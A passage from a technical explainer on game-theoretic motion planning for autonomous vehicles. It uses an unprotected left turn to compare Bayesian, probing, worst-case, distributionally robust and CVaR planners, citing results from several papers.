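The human does not know the AV's type either. It might be a robotaxi that stops for everyone or one that takes any gap it can. Game theorists call this a Bayesian game: each player knows their own type and has only probabilities for the others'. A strategy s is then a rule that gives an action for each type the player might be. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player best-responds on average. For a player i of type t, facing a player j of unknown type t′, this means

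Σ p(t′ | t) u_i(s_i(t), s_j(t′)) ≥ Σ p(t′ | t) u_i(a, s_j(t′)) for every action a,

with both sums over t′.

On the left turn, suppose a timid AV always waits, a bold AV goes if that gives it a higher payoff, and the human thinks the AV is bold with probability r. If bold AVs go, the human's expected payoff is −100r + 10(1 − r) = 10 − 110r from proceeding and 0 from yielding, so the human yields only if r is at least 1/11 (about 9%). Below that, the only equilibrium without randomising has the human proceed and the bold AV wait. A strong enough reputation for timidity therefore makes even a bold AV wait. Above 1/11 there are again two such equilibria, one with each driver going first, so uncertainty about types does not remove the problem of choosing between them.

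*How Shall I Drive?* (2019) models this two-sided guessing in the planner, which estimates the human's intent together with the human's estimate of the AV's intent. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* simplifies the problem by assuming a common prior, meaning that all drivers know the same probabilities over everyone's types, on the grounds that they have all watched the same movements. But a driver who has read that robotaxis always brake starts with a different r from the one the AV's designers assumed, and this is when the human proceeds unexpectedly.

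The same paper compared averaging over types, which were preferred speeds, with planning for the most likely type alone. There were 500 simulated runs per scenario, and the table shows the average closest distance between the AV and another car.

| How the AV planned | Intersection | Merge |
|---|---|---|
| For the likeliest type, fixed belief | 2.39 m | 2.12 m |
| Averaging over types, fixed belief | 2.83 m | 2.35 m |
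| For the likeliest type, updated belief | 2.87 m | 2.20 m |
| Averaging over types, updated belief | 2.95 m | 2.32 m |

Averaging kept the AV farther from other cars in every comparison. Updating the belief helped the likeliest-type planner most, presumably because a wrong guess hurts that planner most. In one intersection run, the belief was split 51% to 49% between two possibilities for each of two other cars. The AV that planned for the likelier one expected both cars to slow down and crashed when they didn't, while the averaging AV got through the intersection.

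The test favored both planners in some respects. The AV had the true frequencies of the driver types, and the other cars had access to everyone's intentions and drove according to an equilibrium, which few people would do.

A planner can average over driver types without committing to one compromise path. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2023) computes a path for each hypothesis about the human's intent and updates the probabilities as the human moves. The paths in a contingency plan typically share their first part and branch at the point where the AV expects to know more. On the left turn, the AV would creep forward for a second with both a turn and a stop prepared.

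### Iterative best response with a check on its own forecasts

*Driving is a Game*, from December 2025, applies Bayes' rule to something other than driver types. Its method, Bayesian Iterative Best Response (BIBeR), estimates how far the AV should trust its own predictions of how each driver will respond. At each planning step:

1. A learned model forecasts five possible paths for each nearby car over the next four seconds, without regard to the AV's plan.
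2. A rule-based generator proposes 128 paths for the AV, all with equal weight.
3. The planner gives each AV path a score R for distance from the other cars' weighted paths, progress and comfort, and multiplies the path's weight by exp(cR).
4. It reweights the paths of each other car in the same way, one car after another, but scores them only on distance.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for ten rounds and drives along the AV path that ends up likeliest.

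The number c, between 0 and 1, is the planner's confidence in its adjusted forecast for a given car. After each observation, the planner uses Bayes' rule to compute c from how well the adjusted and original forecasts fit the car's actual movement. If a path scores −1.5, one round removes 78% of its weight when c is 1 but only 26% when c is 0.2. When a driver has not been responding as predicted, c is low, so the forecast stays close to the original and the AV drives more like a predict-then-plan car.

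A planner that averages over fixed forecasts would stop after the first pass through step 3. One round of BIBeR is nearly equivalent, because each round updates the AV's paths first, so the AV has responded to the forecasts but not to anyone's reaction. In randomly chosen ordinary scenes, one round scored 89.89 out of 100 and ten rounds scored 90.92, so averaging evidently performs nearly as well in everyday traffic. Left turns took an average of 2.22 rounds to settle, compared with 1.33 for scenes in which the AV was standing still in traffic.

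The comparison with SPDM is more revealing. SPDM chooses from the same kind of proposals but assumes that every other car will hold its speed. The results cover two kinds of simulated traffic, one that follows IDM and one controlled by a neural network trained to drive more like people.

| Scenes | Simulated traffic | BIBeR | SPDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 lane changes | Learned | 70.03 | 63.40 |
| 30 lane changes | IDM | 81.17 | 84.07 |
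| Selected hard scenes | Learned | 75.72 | 75.01 |
| 1,118 mostly routine scenes | Learned | 87.36 | 88.53 |

BIBeR does clearly better where the AV has to negotiate with traffic that reacts somewhat like people. It does worse on the same lane changes when the traffic follows IDM, although a version that first discards proposals that conflict with constant-speed forecasts scored 84.53 there. In the lane changes where BIBeR did better, the gain came from safety margins, with its score for keeping enough time to avoid a collision rising from 66.7 to 86.7. Its comfort score fell from 93.3 to 73.3, and progress dropped slightly.

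Steps 3 and 4 assume that other drivers are inclined to make room for the AV, because the other cars' scores leave out their own progress and the AV updates before they do. When the AV updated last, performance dropped significantly. On the left turn, this design would favour the equilibrium in which the AV goes first. Its main protection against a driver who won't cooperate is c, which falls only after the driver has failed to respond. Confidence estimation improved the time-to-collision score, most of all in lane changes, but had no consistent effect on the other scores.

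### Acting to find out

The expected-payoff planner in the worked example learns only what the driver happens to reveal about their type. An AV can also choose its movements partly to get the driver to reveal more. Researchers call this probing.

Suppose the AV's belief that the driver will yield is 0.3. Based on the payoff table alone, it should wait. But both types of driver keep their speed while the AV stands still, so it learns nothing by waiting. If it edges forward for a second, the yielding type eases off with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.1, as before. The AV therefore has a 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31% chance of seeing the driver ease off, which would raise its belief to 0.77 and make Creep worth 3.7. Otherwise, its belief falls to 0.09 and it waits, for a payoff of 0. The information is worth 0.31 × 3.7, or about 1.2 points, on average. Even if the AV loses 1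 point by edging forward, which is the average loss from Creep at a belief of 0.3, probing is slightly better than waiting.

*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) makes gathering information an explicit goal. Its AV drives in front of a human and estimates the human's preferred speed. It starts with 30 equally likely candidate speeds, then alternates five seconds of watching with five seconds of choosing the movements it expects to change its belief most. In a simulation where the driver preferred 25 m/s, the probing AV's best estimate after 50 seconds was 23.56 m/s, while an AV that only watched estimated 19.86 m/s. Both cars had started at 20 m/s, and a driver stuck behind a slower car looks like one who prefers that speed.

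The hidden type can also be a level of reasoning. In *Anytime Game-Theoretic Planning with Active Reasoning About Humans’ Latent States*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) built a planner that reasons about a person's cognitive limits and possible irrationality while interacting with them. It searches over the beliefs it might later hold about the person, subject to a limit on the chance of an unsafe outcome. *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (2023) similarly combined iterated reasoning, inference and active learning to change lanes in real time in a realistic driving simulator.

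The left turn shows how much such a planner can learn about a quantal level-k driver from one action. With λ = 0.05 and a maxmax level 0, a level-1 human yields 99.3% of the time, as before. A level-2 human expects the AV to wait and yields only 38% of the time. If the AV starts with even odds and sees the driver yield, its belief in level 1 rises only to 72%. If it sees the driver proceed, that belief falls to 1%. At λ = 0.01 the two levels behave much more alike, so the planner has to estimate the precision λ as well as the level.

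Newer planners can probe without an explicit reward for information. The planner in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches a tree of possible reactions and updates its belief along each branch, so a movement scores better if what it reveals improves later ones. In a simulated merge, the AV sped up after 0.8 seconds, the other car gave way, and the AV, now confident that it faced a cautious driver, merged in front. In a roundabout with an aggressive driver, the probe failed to open a gap and the AV drove another lap. On the highway, the planner took roughly 0.3 to 0.65 seconds to solve each problem, too slow for its 0.2-second steps. The simulated drivers also followed the same two-type model that the planner used to interpret them.

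*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) combines probing with influence. The AV keeps a belief over three intents (aggressive, neutral and cooperative) and over several ways of carrying out each one, such as gradual or sudden braking. One part of its objective is to reduce the entropy of the belief, −Σ β log β, which is largest when the possibilities are equally likely. On the left turn, with logarithms to base 2, entropy is 1 at an even belief, 0.50 after one easing and 0.11 after two. The other part steers the AV towards target behaviour chosen to encourage cooperation.

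In 500 simulated runs per scenario, this planner completed 96% of lane merges and 94% of crossings at an intersection without signals. The method of Wang and colleagues completed 82% and 78%, and the best of the three comparison planners 92% and 88%. Merging took 2.0 seconds on average, less than half the time of any other planner, though the AV left smaller gaps to other cars. These are good results, but the simulated drivers react predictably to a probe, so the results are much weaker evidence of how the planner would perform among people who might ignore one.

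### Pressure on other drivers

A probe works by making another person react, and that person has not agreed to take part. In the example above, edging forward gains the AV about 1.2 points before subtracting its own losses from the probe. But a proceeding driver who has to steer round the AV's nose gets 5 points instead of 10. At a belief of 0.3, the driver proceeds with probability 0.7, so the human's expected loss is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points, nearly three times the AV's gain. An expected-payoff planner leaves this loss out unless the AV's own payoff includes it.

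The objection is stronger when the AV tries to influence other drivers. Once the AV of Wang and colleagues has learned that the driver behind wants to go fast, it slows down in front of them until they change lanes. This is meant to help the driver move into a faster lane through the widest gap, but the driver sees only a car braking for no apparent reason. Influence also makes drivers' behavior harder to interpret, because a driver who gives way to an advancing AV may have been willing to yield or may have been frightened into it. If the AV records both as "cooperative", it will learn that pressuring drivers works.

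Human drivers, however, probe each other all the time. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pride and Prejudice*, fitted a model of lane changes as mutual signalling to recorded highway traffic. It predicted mandatory lane changes with up to 20% less error than a model without communication. Drivers differed greatly in how willing they were to probe. They also note that people may exploit and bully cautious AVs, and an AV that never tests anyone's willingness to yield invites that.

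The safeguards differ in whom they protect. Wang and colleagues add a safety term to the AV's objective, with a weight they choose by trial. Chakravarty and colleagues cap the tail risk of each manoeuvre, meaning the average loss over its worst simulated outcomes. The model in *Pride and Prejudice* penalises a driver's manoeuvre for the braking it forces on others, which comes closest of the three to counting the human's loss. An AV with such a penalty would still probe when enough was at stake, but its objective would count the inconvenience to others against doing so.

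### Where averaging goes wrong

After two easings, the AV in the worked example goes with a belief of 64/65. If that belief is right, one in 65 such turns ends in a crash. The planner still chooses to go because it maximizes only the average payoff, which is 8.3. Zhu and colleagues' planner weighs each sampled reaction by its probability. It also lets the AV violate its safety margins for a penalty, which is smaller for less probable branches. This keeps the AV from freezing because of improbable reactions, but it also gives little weight to the reactions of a rare aggressive driver.

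A larger penalty for crashing helps little. With a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, a third easing is enough to make the AV go. With a loss of a million, the odds of yielding must exceed about 250,000 to 1, and six easings in a row give 262,144 to 1. Each easing multiplies the odds, so if the assumed probabilities are wrong, the AV can become confident enough to go despite almost any penalty.

Those probabilities will be wrong if the list of types is incomplete. Suppose that 45% of drivers yield, 45% proceed as before, and the remaining 10% ease off just as often as yielding drivers do, perhaps to look at the junction, and then carry on. An AV that models only the first two types starts with equal probability on each, and after two easings it puts the probability of yielding at 0.98. The true chance is 0.81, so Go is worth −11.1, while the AV calculates 8.3. Further easing never raises the true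 chance above 0.82. Bayes' rule cannot correct the omission, because a type that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

A wrong prior causes similar harm even when the list of driver types is complete. Suppose the AV starts with a 0.9 probability that the other driver will yield, when only half of drivers do. Seeing the driver ease off once raises that probability to 0.986, and the AV turns. The correct probability is 0.89, so one such turn in nine ends in a crash. More evidence would eventually correct the AV's belief, but it turns before getting that evidence.

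The last difficulty is that the AV may have to start its turn before it can tell whether the other driver will yield. A driver at 30 mph who brakes comfortably, at 3 m/s², needs about 30 metres to stop, and so can wait until 2.2 seconds before the conflict point to start braking. Until then, a driver who intends to yield may look the same as one who doesn't, yet the AV's turn takes about five seconds. Probing can produce evidence earlier, but only if there is room to probe. Chakravarty and colleagues report that in dense, very fast traffic their AV could not make meaningful probes, sometimes misjudged aggressive drivers, and committed to paths that ended in crashes.

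## The robust response: planning for the worst driver type still possible

An AV that averages over driver types can turn too soon if its probabilities for those types are wrong. A robust planner doesn't use these probabilities. For each action, it predicts the outcome with every driver type still possible, then picks the action whose worst outcome is best.

### The worst action and the worst driver

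An older and simpler rule, maximin, considers everything the other driver could do and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad:

a* = argmax_a min_b u(a, b),

where argmax_a means "the action a that maximises". On the left turn, the worst outcome is −100 if the AV goes, −4 if it creeps and 0 if it waits, so it waits. Nothing the AV observes can change this. A driver who has slowed to walking pace can still speed up again, so a maximin AV waits for that driver just as it waits for one who is accelerating.

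Maximin makes sense in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, because the opponent is looking for the most damaging move. On the left turn, the human also loses 100 in a crash, so a driver who did whatever was worst for a turning AV would also be choosing their own worst outcome.

Taking the worst case over driver types excludes such behaviour unless some type on the list would do it. The AV then chooses

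a* = argmax_a min_θ Σ_b P_θ(b | h, a) u(a, b),

with the minimum over the types still possible. Take the three types from the earlier example: courteous drivers, firm drivers, who yield only to an AV that has committed to the turn, and drivers who never yield.

| AV's action | Courteous | Firm | Never yields | Worst of courteous and firm | Worst of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | 10 | −100 | 10 | −100 |
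| Creep | 6 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the AV can rule out drivers who never yield, it goes, because both of the other types would let it through. Otherwise it waits, whereas a maximin AV waits even when it can rule those drivers out.

For each type, the AV's expected payoff is an average over the actions that type might take, so it is never lower than the payoff from the worst action. The two are equal only if the type would certainly respond with the most harmful action, as a driver who never yields does when the AV goes. The difference is large for drivers who make occasional mistakes. A noisy driver with λ = 0.05 yields to a turning AV 99.3% of the time, so Go is worth 9.3 against that type, but the maximin value of Go is still −100.

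### Games in which players know only what is possible

Aghassi and Bertsimas developed the theory of robust games in 2006 as a way to plan against a set of possibilities. In *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2020) relate it to an old distinction between risk and ambiguity. Under risk, a player knows the probabilities and can average over the possibilities, as in a Bayesian game, while under ambiguity a player cannot settle on one set of probabilities or does not trust any.

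In a robust game, each player's payoff depends on some parameter α whose value is unknown. The player knows only the set W of values it might take, and judges an action x by its guaranteed payoff:

ρ(x, y) = min over α in W of f(α; x, y),

where y stands for the other players' actions. In a robust-optimisation equilibrium, every player's action has the highest guaranteed payoff, given what the others do. If W shrinks to a single value, this becomes an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

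Crespi and colleagues add a parameter δ that runs from 0, where the player is certain of one value, to 1, where the whole set is possible. They also define the opportunity cost of uncertainty, which is how much more a player could earn by being less uncertain while the others' actions stay the same. If an AV waits in case the oncoming driver never yields, but the driver is yielding, its opportunity cost is 10 points. They concede that a robust player's attitude "may appear paranoid", because it amounts to assuming that nature will pick the unknown value to hurt the player.

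An AV usually knows its own payoffs but not what type of driver it faces, and the value of Go is 10 or −100 depending on that type. Sarkar and colleagues therefore still plan for the worst case over a set, but their set consists of driver types. They also drop the requirement that every player plan this way, so the AV is the robust player and the human may follow any of several other models.

The same worst-case form works for unknowns other than driver type. The planner in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) generates samples of sensor noise that would lead to a collision, then chooses the AV's actions to maximise the smallest distance to the other car over all the samples and all future moments. The other car always follows IDM, so the uncertainty is in the sensor readings and not in the driver type. Using a fixed number of samples keeps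 the calculation small, as does using a short list of driver types.

### Three layers of drivers

Sarkar and colleagues sort models of driving into three layers, by how much each one reasons about other drivers:

- The non-strategic layer holds the two automata.
- The strategic layer holds the level-1 driver and the two satisficing equilibria, each of which assumes one view of how the other driver reasons.
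- The robust layer reasons about which of these models the other driver is following. It is meant for the AV's planner more than as a description of people.

Sarkar's doctoral thesis, *Empirical Game Theoretic Models for Autonomous Driving* (2022), which develops the framework further, gives two reasons for the top layer: drivers reason in different ways, and one driver's actions usually fit several models. For example, an oncoming driver who slows down may be an accommodating automaton, which waits whenever waiting is safe enough, or a level-1 driver who has concluded that the AV will push through. If the AV then hesitates, the automaton may keep waiting while the level-1 driver goes ahead. A planner that assumed only one of these models would be wrong about the other kind of driver.

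Sarkar defines the robust layer by its ability to reason over models, and notes that a planner could average over them, as in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, instead of planning for the worst case. The choice of the worst case was practical, because the method works out which driver types are possible but gives no probabilities for them.

### The planner's three steps

The planner starts with the 25 driver types described earlier. Each type pairs a safety threshold γ with one of the five models in the lower layers. For example, one type is a level-1 driver with γ = 0.5.

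**Discarding types.** The planner keeps only the combinations that could have produced everything the driver has done so far. For an automaton, it checks the driver's moves against the threshold, as a level-1 driver does. For a level-1 driver, every move must have been a best response to the automata that were still possible at the time. For the equilibrium models, every move must have been one of the acceptable actions.

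The list can shrink quickly, even within two observations. Suppose it contains only the ten automata, and the oncoming driver is the one from the level-k section, who kept going at first and waited once the AV had crept forward. Four of the ten would have kept going at first: the accommodating driver with γ = 1, and the non-accommodating drivers with γ = −1, −0.5 and 0. After the AV creeps forward, three of the four would still proceed, so the AV should not turn yet. When the driver waits, those three are ruled out, leaving only the non-accommodating driver with γ = 0. That driver proceeds only when some way of proceeding scores above 0, so the AV can turn as long as its movement keeps every such score at 0 or below.

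**Choosing the response.** Let B(h) be the set of types still possible after history h, and A_θ(h) the set of actions that type θ might take next. Equation 4 of the 2021 paper, in this notation, is

a* = argmax_a min_{θ in B(h)} max_{b in A_θ(h)} u(a, b; γ_R).

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

1. The max takes one driver type and one AV action, and finds the highest payoff the AV could get from any of the actions that type might take.
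2. The min compares those payoffs across all the types still possible and keeps the lowest.
3. The argmax picks the AV action for which that lowest payoff is highest.

The drivers move at the same time in this model, so A_θ(h) depends on what has already happened, not on the action the AV is about to take. A firm driver who yields only to a committed AV therefore yields one step after the AV commits.

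The last symbol, γ_R, is the AV's own safety threshold, which works like a human driver's. Suppose an action against the worst type would score −0.4 for safety and 0.9 for progress. An AV with γ_R = 0.1 counts this as −0.4, because the safety score is below its threshold, but an AV with γ_R = −0.5 counts it as 0.9. The planner is robust to uncertainty about other drivers, but it would still drive recklessly if γ_R were set too low.

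Sarkar gives an example in which the planner's car is driving straight and another car is turning right into its path. Three types of turning driver are still possible. For one of the planner's actions, the highest payoffs against the three types are −0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, so the minimum is −0.5. Maximin covers every action available to the turning driver and gives −1.

### The left turn

Suppose the AV thinks the oncoming driver is either a type that will yield or a type that will proceed. Each type has only one action, so the inner max is trivial.

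| Types still possible | Go | Creep | Wait | The AV's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding and proceeding | −100 | −4 | 0 | Wait |
| Yielding only | 10 | 6 | 0 | Go |
| Proceeding only | −100 | −4 | 0 | Wait |

The robust planner waits at first. If the driver then slows in a way the proceeding type never would, the planner rules out that type and switches straight from Wait to Go. The expected-payoff planner creeps when the probability it assigns to yielding is between 0.4 and 0.96.

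The robust planner's answer also doesn't depend on how common each type is, so it is the same whether 40% of drivers proceed or one in a million does.

### When one type could do either thing

The inner max matters whenever a single type has more than one possible action. Suppose only one type remains, and a driver of this type might either yield or proceed. A planner could plan for the better of the two actions, their average or the worse one. The table assumes that the driver is equally likely to do either.

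| How the planner scores the two actions | Go | Creep | Wait | The AV's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best (as in equation 4) | 10 | 6 | 0 | Go |
| Average | −45 | 1 | 0 | Creep |
| Worst (the same as maximin here) | −100 | −4 | 0 | Wait |

Taken literally, equation 4 would have the AV go in front of a driver who has a 50% chance of hitting it. The formula assumes the worst about which type of driver the AV faces, but it assumes that a driver of that type will act favorably.

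Sarkar's thesis supports the literal reading. It describes the innermost operator as the most the planner can achieve against each type, and in the right-turn example it gives the planner the better result against drivers who had two acceptable paths. It justifies the rule by arguing that driving is mostly not adversarial, so the minimum should be taken over types and not over all actions. This is a good argument for the minimum, but not a reason to expect that a driver with two acceptable actions will choose the one that is better for the AV.

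The optimism is fairly mild for the two automata, because an automaton's threshold and situation determine whether the driver will wait or proceed, and the max only picks between faster and slower ways of doing so. But the list of 25 types also includes drivers in a safety-satisfied equilibrium with γ = −1. Such a driver accepts any action with a safety score of at least −1, the bottom of the scale, and so may do anything, including crash. No observation can rule this type out, and the planner can never predict what such a driver will do next.

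This type is on the list at every step, so how the planner scores it matters a great deal. If the planner used the worst of the type's actions for the AV, the result would be plain maximin for the whole encounter, and the AV would never turn. Equation 4 instead uses the best of the type's actions. Because this type might do anything, no other type can then give the AV a higher payoff, so it never lowers the minimum and has no effect as long as any other type remains.

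An oncoming driver might stop when proceeding would have been safe (waiting scores 0.9 and proceeding 0.8), then proceed when it isn't (0.6 and −0.6). None of the ten automata would do both. If no other model fits the driver either, the only type left is the one that might do anything. Equation 4 then gives Go a value of 10, so the AV would turn in front of the driver it has the most reason to avoid.

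This follows from the formula, and a real planner could have other safeguards. Still, it shows that a designer must choose the equation and the list of types together. A worst-case planner needs types that make specific predictions, because a type that permits everything either stops the car for good or has no effect on the plan until it is the only type left. Very permissive drivers do appear in this framework, since the recorded drivers who matched safety-satisfied equilibrium had an average γ close to −1.

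Assuming the best does no harm in some situations. Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, simulated two small single-seat vehicles travelling side by side so that their passengers could talk. Each vehicle scored every combination of a path for itself and a path for its partner. In the standard method, both vehicles choose the combination that is best for the pair. An optimistic version, which assumed the partner would do whatever was best for the vehicle doing the planning, performed no differently over 24 paired runs, with a difference in progress of 0.001 and an uncertainty of 0.027. The two vehicles had nearly the same objectives, so the partner's best move for one was usually good for the other. At a left turn, however, the AV's best outcome requires the human to give up priority.

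### How one implausible driver stops the car

The more familiar complaint about worst-case planning is that it is too cautious. Crespi and colleagues state the underlying property for robust games: a worst-case payoff can only stay the same or fall as the set of possibilities grows. For an AV, this means each driver type the designers add can make a risky action look worse but never better.

Suppose one oncoming driver in a million never yields, and all the others would yield to the AV. Going is worth almost 10 on average. Even if a crash lost the AV a million points instead of 100, going would be worth about 9. The robust AV still waits for every driver until it sees something that rules out the type that never yields. Adding a rare but real type of reckless driver to the list of possible types therefore makes the AV more hesitant with everybody, while leaving that type off makes it bolder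 but no safer.

*Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (2025) also argues that planners that judge each plan by a pessimistic measure of risk may give little or no weight to normal behaviour, and so drive too cautiously. In the one-in-a-million example, the robust planner would choose the same plan if the other 999,999 drivers did not exist.

Few experiments have measured this drawback directly. Morales and Ferreri also tested a maximin version, in which each vehicle assumed that its partner would make the worst move available. Progress fell by 0.054, with an uncertainty of 0.034; the standard method's progress was about 0.87 in one direction of travel. In the other direction, stalls rose from 0.08 to 0.42 per run, but the increase over both directions was only 0.08, with an uncertainty of 0.16. These effects are small and noisy, and they come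 from slow indoor vehicles that were trying to cooperate, but they are in the direction the theory predicts.

People's reactions can make a robust AV wait longer over time. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) notes that if a robot always stops for obstacles, pedestrians quickly learn that they can push in front of it. Drivers could learn the same about a robust AV. The AV waits because some drivers might never yield, and as other drivers learn that they don't need to yield either, the type it guards against becomes more common. The AV's rule stays the same, because a robust planner's choice doesn't depend on how common a type is, but it has to wait for more cars before a driver gives it a reason to go.

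### Ruling drivers out

The robust planner reduces over-caution by discarding driver types. The AV first guards against every type, then only against those that the driver of a particular car could still be. *Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sankar and Han, 2019) used a gradual version of this approach for lane changes on a simulated highway.

Their AV plans for the worst-case error in its forecast of where another car will be. Part of the error comes from the simplified vehicle model and part from not knowing the driver, and the worst case covers both. The AV considers two kinds of driver, an aggressive level-0 driver who treats other cars as stationary obstacles and a cautious level-1 driver. At the start, it assumes everyone is aggressive. After each move, it adds a fixed amount to the probability of whichever kind better matched the move, then rescales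 the probabilities so they add to 1. It then multiplies the part of the error that comes from not knowing the driver by the probability that the driver is aggressive.

Suppose that part is 5 metres and the fixed amount is 0.25. The probability that the driver is aggressive falls to 1/1.25 = 0.8 after one cautious move, 0.64 after two and 0.51 after three. The AV allows for 4 metres of error, then 3.2, then about 2.6, so it needs a smaller gap for the lane change each time. If the driver keeps behaving aggressively, the probability stays at 1 and the AV keeps the full margin.

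Sarkar and colleagues' planner rules out a type the first time the driver makes a move inconsistent with it. That is faster, but the planner can't rule out any type if all of them would make the same move. A driver who would yield to a moving AV has no reason to slow down for a stationary one, so as long as the robust AV waits in case the driver never yields, it can't rule that type out.

An expected-payoff planner can avoid getting stuck by probing, but a strict worst-case planner won't probe. Suppose edging forward for a second reveals the driver's type but lowers the AV's payoff by 1 point. The AV ends up with 10 − 1 = 9 points if the driver yields and −1 if the driver proceeds. Waiting is worth 0, which is better than the worst case of −1, so the AV stays where it is. Raising the reward for completing the turn doesn't change this, because the AV can't complete the turn when it faces the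 worst type of driver.

Penalizing the AV for lost time helps. If the penalty for waiting exceeds 1 point, the probe becomes the better choice. In the single-step table, the AV creeps once the penalty exceeds 4. It still won't make the full turn while the driver might proceed, however large the penalty, because the worst case is −100 for Go and only −4 for Creep. A careful human driver behaves in roughly the same way. Someone has to choose the penalty, which determines how hard the AV presses other drivers.

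Discarding types can also make the AV too bold. In the example from the previous section, a driver who means to proceed still eases off the accelerator in one second out of ten. If the planner assumes a proceeding driver never eases off, it discards the proceeding type the first time the driver does so, and the AV turns. With even odds beforehand, there is still a one in nine chance that the driver will proceed. The expected-payoff planner only creeps on the same evidence. The robust planner takes more risk here because it plans only for the types it has kept, so it has no protection against discarding one by mistake.

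The planner could allow for the fact that proceeding drivers sometimes ease off. But then no amount of easing off completely rules out the proceeding type, so the AV waits however much the driver slows. In practice, a designer would need a cut-off, such as discarding a type when its probability falls below 1%. If each easing is treated as independent evidence, the probability of the proceeding type is 1.5% after two easings and 0.2% after three, so the AV would go after three, one later than the expected-payoff planner. To apply the cut-off, though, the planner needs to know how often each type of driver eases off and how likely each type was to begin with. Worst-case planning was supposed to avoid the need for this information.

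## Between the average and the worst case

Designers often know roughly how common each driver type is, but not the exact frequencies. They might be confident, for instance, that between 60% and 90% of oncoming drivers will yield. An expected-payoff planner has to reduce that range to a single number, and a worst-case planner ignores it. Distributionally robust planning uses the least favourable frequencies in the range. A related method, conditional value at risk, keeps one set of frequencies but averages only over the worst fraction of possible outcomes.

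### Planning for a range of frequencies

Let D be the set of populations the designers consider plausible, where each population p gives a probability p(θ) to every driver type. Let U(a, θ) be the AV's average payoff from action a against type θ. A distributionally robust planner chooses

a* = argmax_a min_{p in D} Σ p(θ) U(a, θ), summed over all types θ.

On the left turn, with a yielding share anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9:

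| AV's action | If 60% yield | If 90% yield | Worst expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | −34 | −1 | −34 |
| Creep | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AV creeps. It would also creep for any other range whose lower end is between 0.4 and 0.96, because with two driver types only the lower end affects its choice.

If D contains a single population, the formula is the expected-payoff rule. If D contains every possible population, the formula becomes the robust response, because for each action D includes a population made up entirely of the worst type for that action.

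A very rare type of driver no longer stops the AV. If the designers are confident that at most 1% of drivers never yield and that all the others yield, going is worth at least 8.9 and creeping at least 5.9, so the AV goes. If they can only be confident that at most 5% never yield, the AV creeps.

### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average payoff over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Loizou (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Game Theory*, gives a formula for losses, which for payoffs becomes

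CVaR_α(a) = max_ζ { ζ − (1/α) E[max(ζ − u, 0)] },

where E is the average over outcomes u of action a. The best ζ is the payoff that separates the worst fraction α from the rest.

Suppose 80% of drivers yield, so creeping has a payoff of 6 with probability 0.8 and −4 with probability 0.2. The worst half of outcomes contains all of the −4s and enough 6s to make up the remaining 0.3 of probability, so its average is (0.2 × −4 + 0.3 × 6)/0.5 = 2. For any α above 0.2, the value of Creep is 6 − 2/α, which is positive only when α is above one third. Go has a negative value at every α, since even its plain average is −12. The AV therefore creeps when α is above one third and waits when it is below.

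At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average over all outcomes. As α approaches 0, CVaR approaches the payoff of the worst outcome that has any probability. This is the worst outcome rather than the worst type, so once α is small enough, a driver who proceeds by mistake once in a thousand turns determines CVaR. A designer who wants the limit to be the robust response can first compute the average payoff against each type, then average over the worst fraction of types.

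### Why the two methods give the same numbers

When the driver has an 80% chance of yielding and α = 1/2, CVaR values Creep at 2 and Go at −34, the same as for the range that starts at 0.6. The values match because CVaR equals the worst average over all reweightings of the outcomes in which the probabilities still add up to 1 and none rises by a factor of more than 1/α. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) uses this theorem. At α = 1/2, the 20% chance that the driver proceeds can at most double to 40%, which leaves a 60% chance of yielding.

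A CVaR planner therefore acts as if refusals were up to 1/α times as common as it believes. This moves both thresholds on the left turn:

| α | The AV creeps if more than this share yield | The AV goes if more than this share yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 85% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 97% | 99.8% |

*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) describes a more general result from finance, that every coherent risk measure is the highest average cost over some set of probability distributions. A risk measure is coherent if it meets four conditions, one of which is that a plan with lower costs in every outcome never counts as riskier. The average, the worst case and CVaR are all coherent.

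A limit on the probability that the cost exceeds some threshold ignores how far the cost exceeds it. In one example, such a limit would rank a plan with a 20% chance of costing 10 billion above one that never costs more than 3, because the first plan's cost is 0.01 lower in another outcome.

Distributional robustness and CVaR involve the same arithmetic, but the reasons for caution differ. Distributional robustness guards against not knowing the frequencies, so it is needed less as data accumulate. CVaR expresses an attitude to risk that can remain even when the frequencies are known exactly.

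Some methods combine CVaR with a set of possible distributions. *DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025), a planner for autonomous driving, takes the worst CVaR over a set that widens when its predictions are uncertain. Loizou defines games in which every player reasons this way, and shows that Nash, Bayesian and robust games are special cases. Combining the two can make a planner much more cautious. In the left-turn example, applying CVaR with α = 1/2 to the range that starts at 60% lowers the value of Creep from 2 to −2, so the AV waits.

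### A planner that derives the range from data

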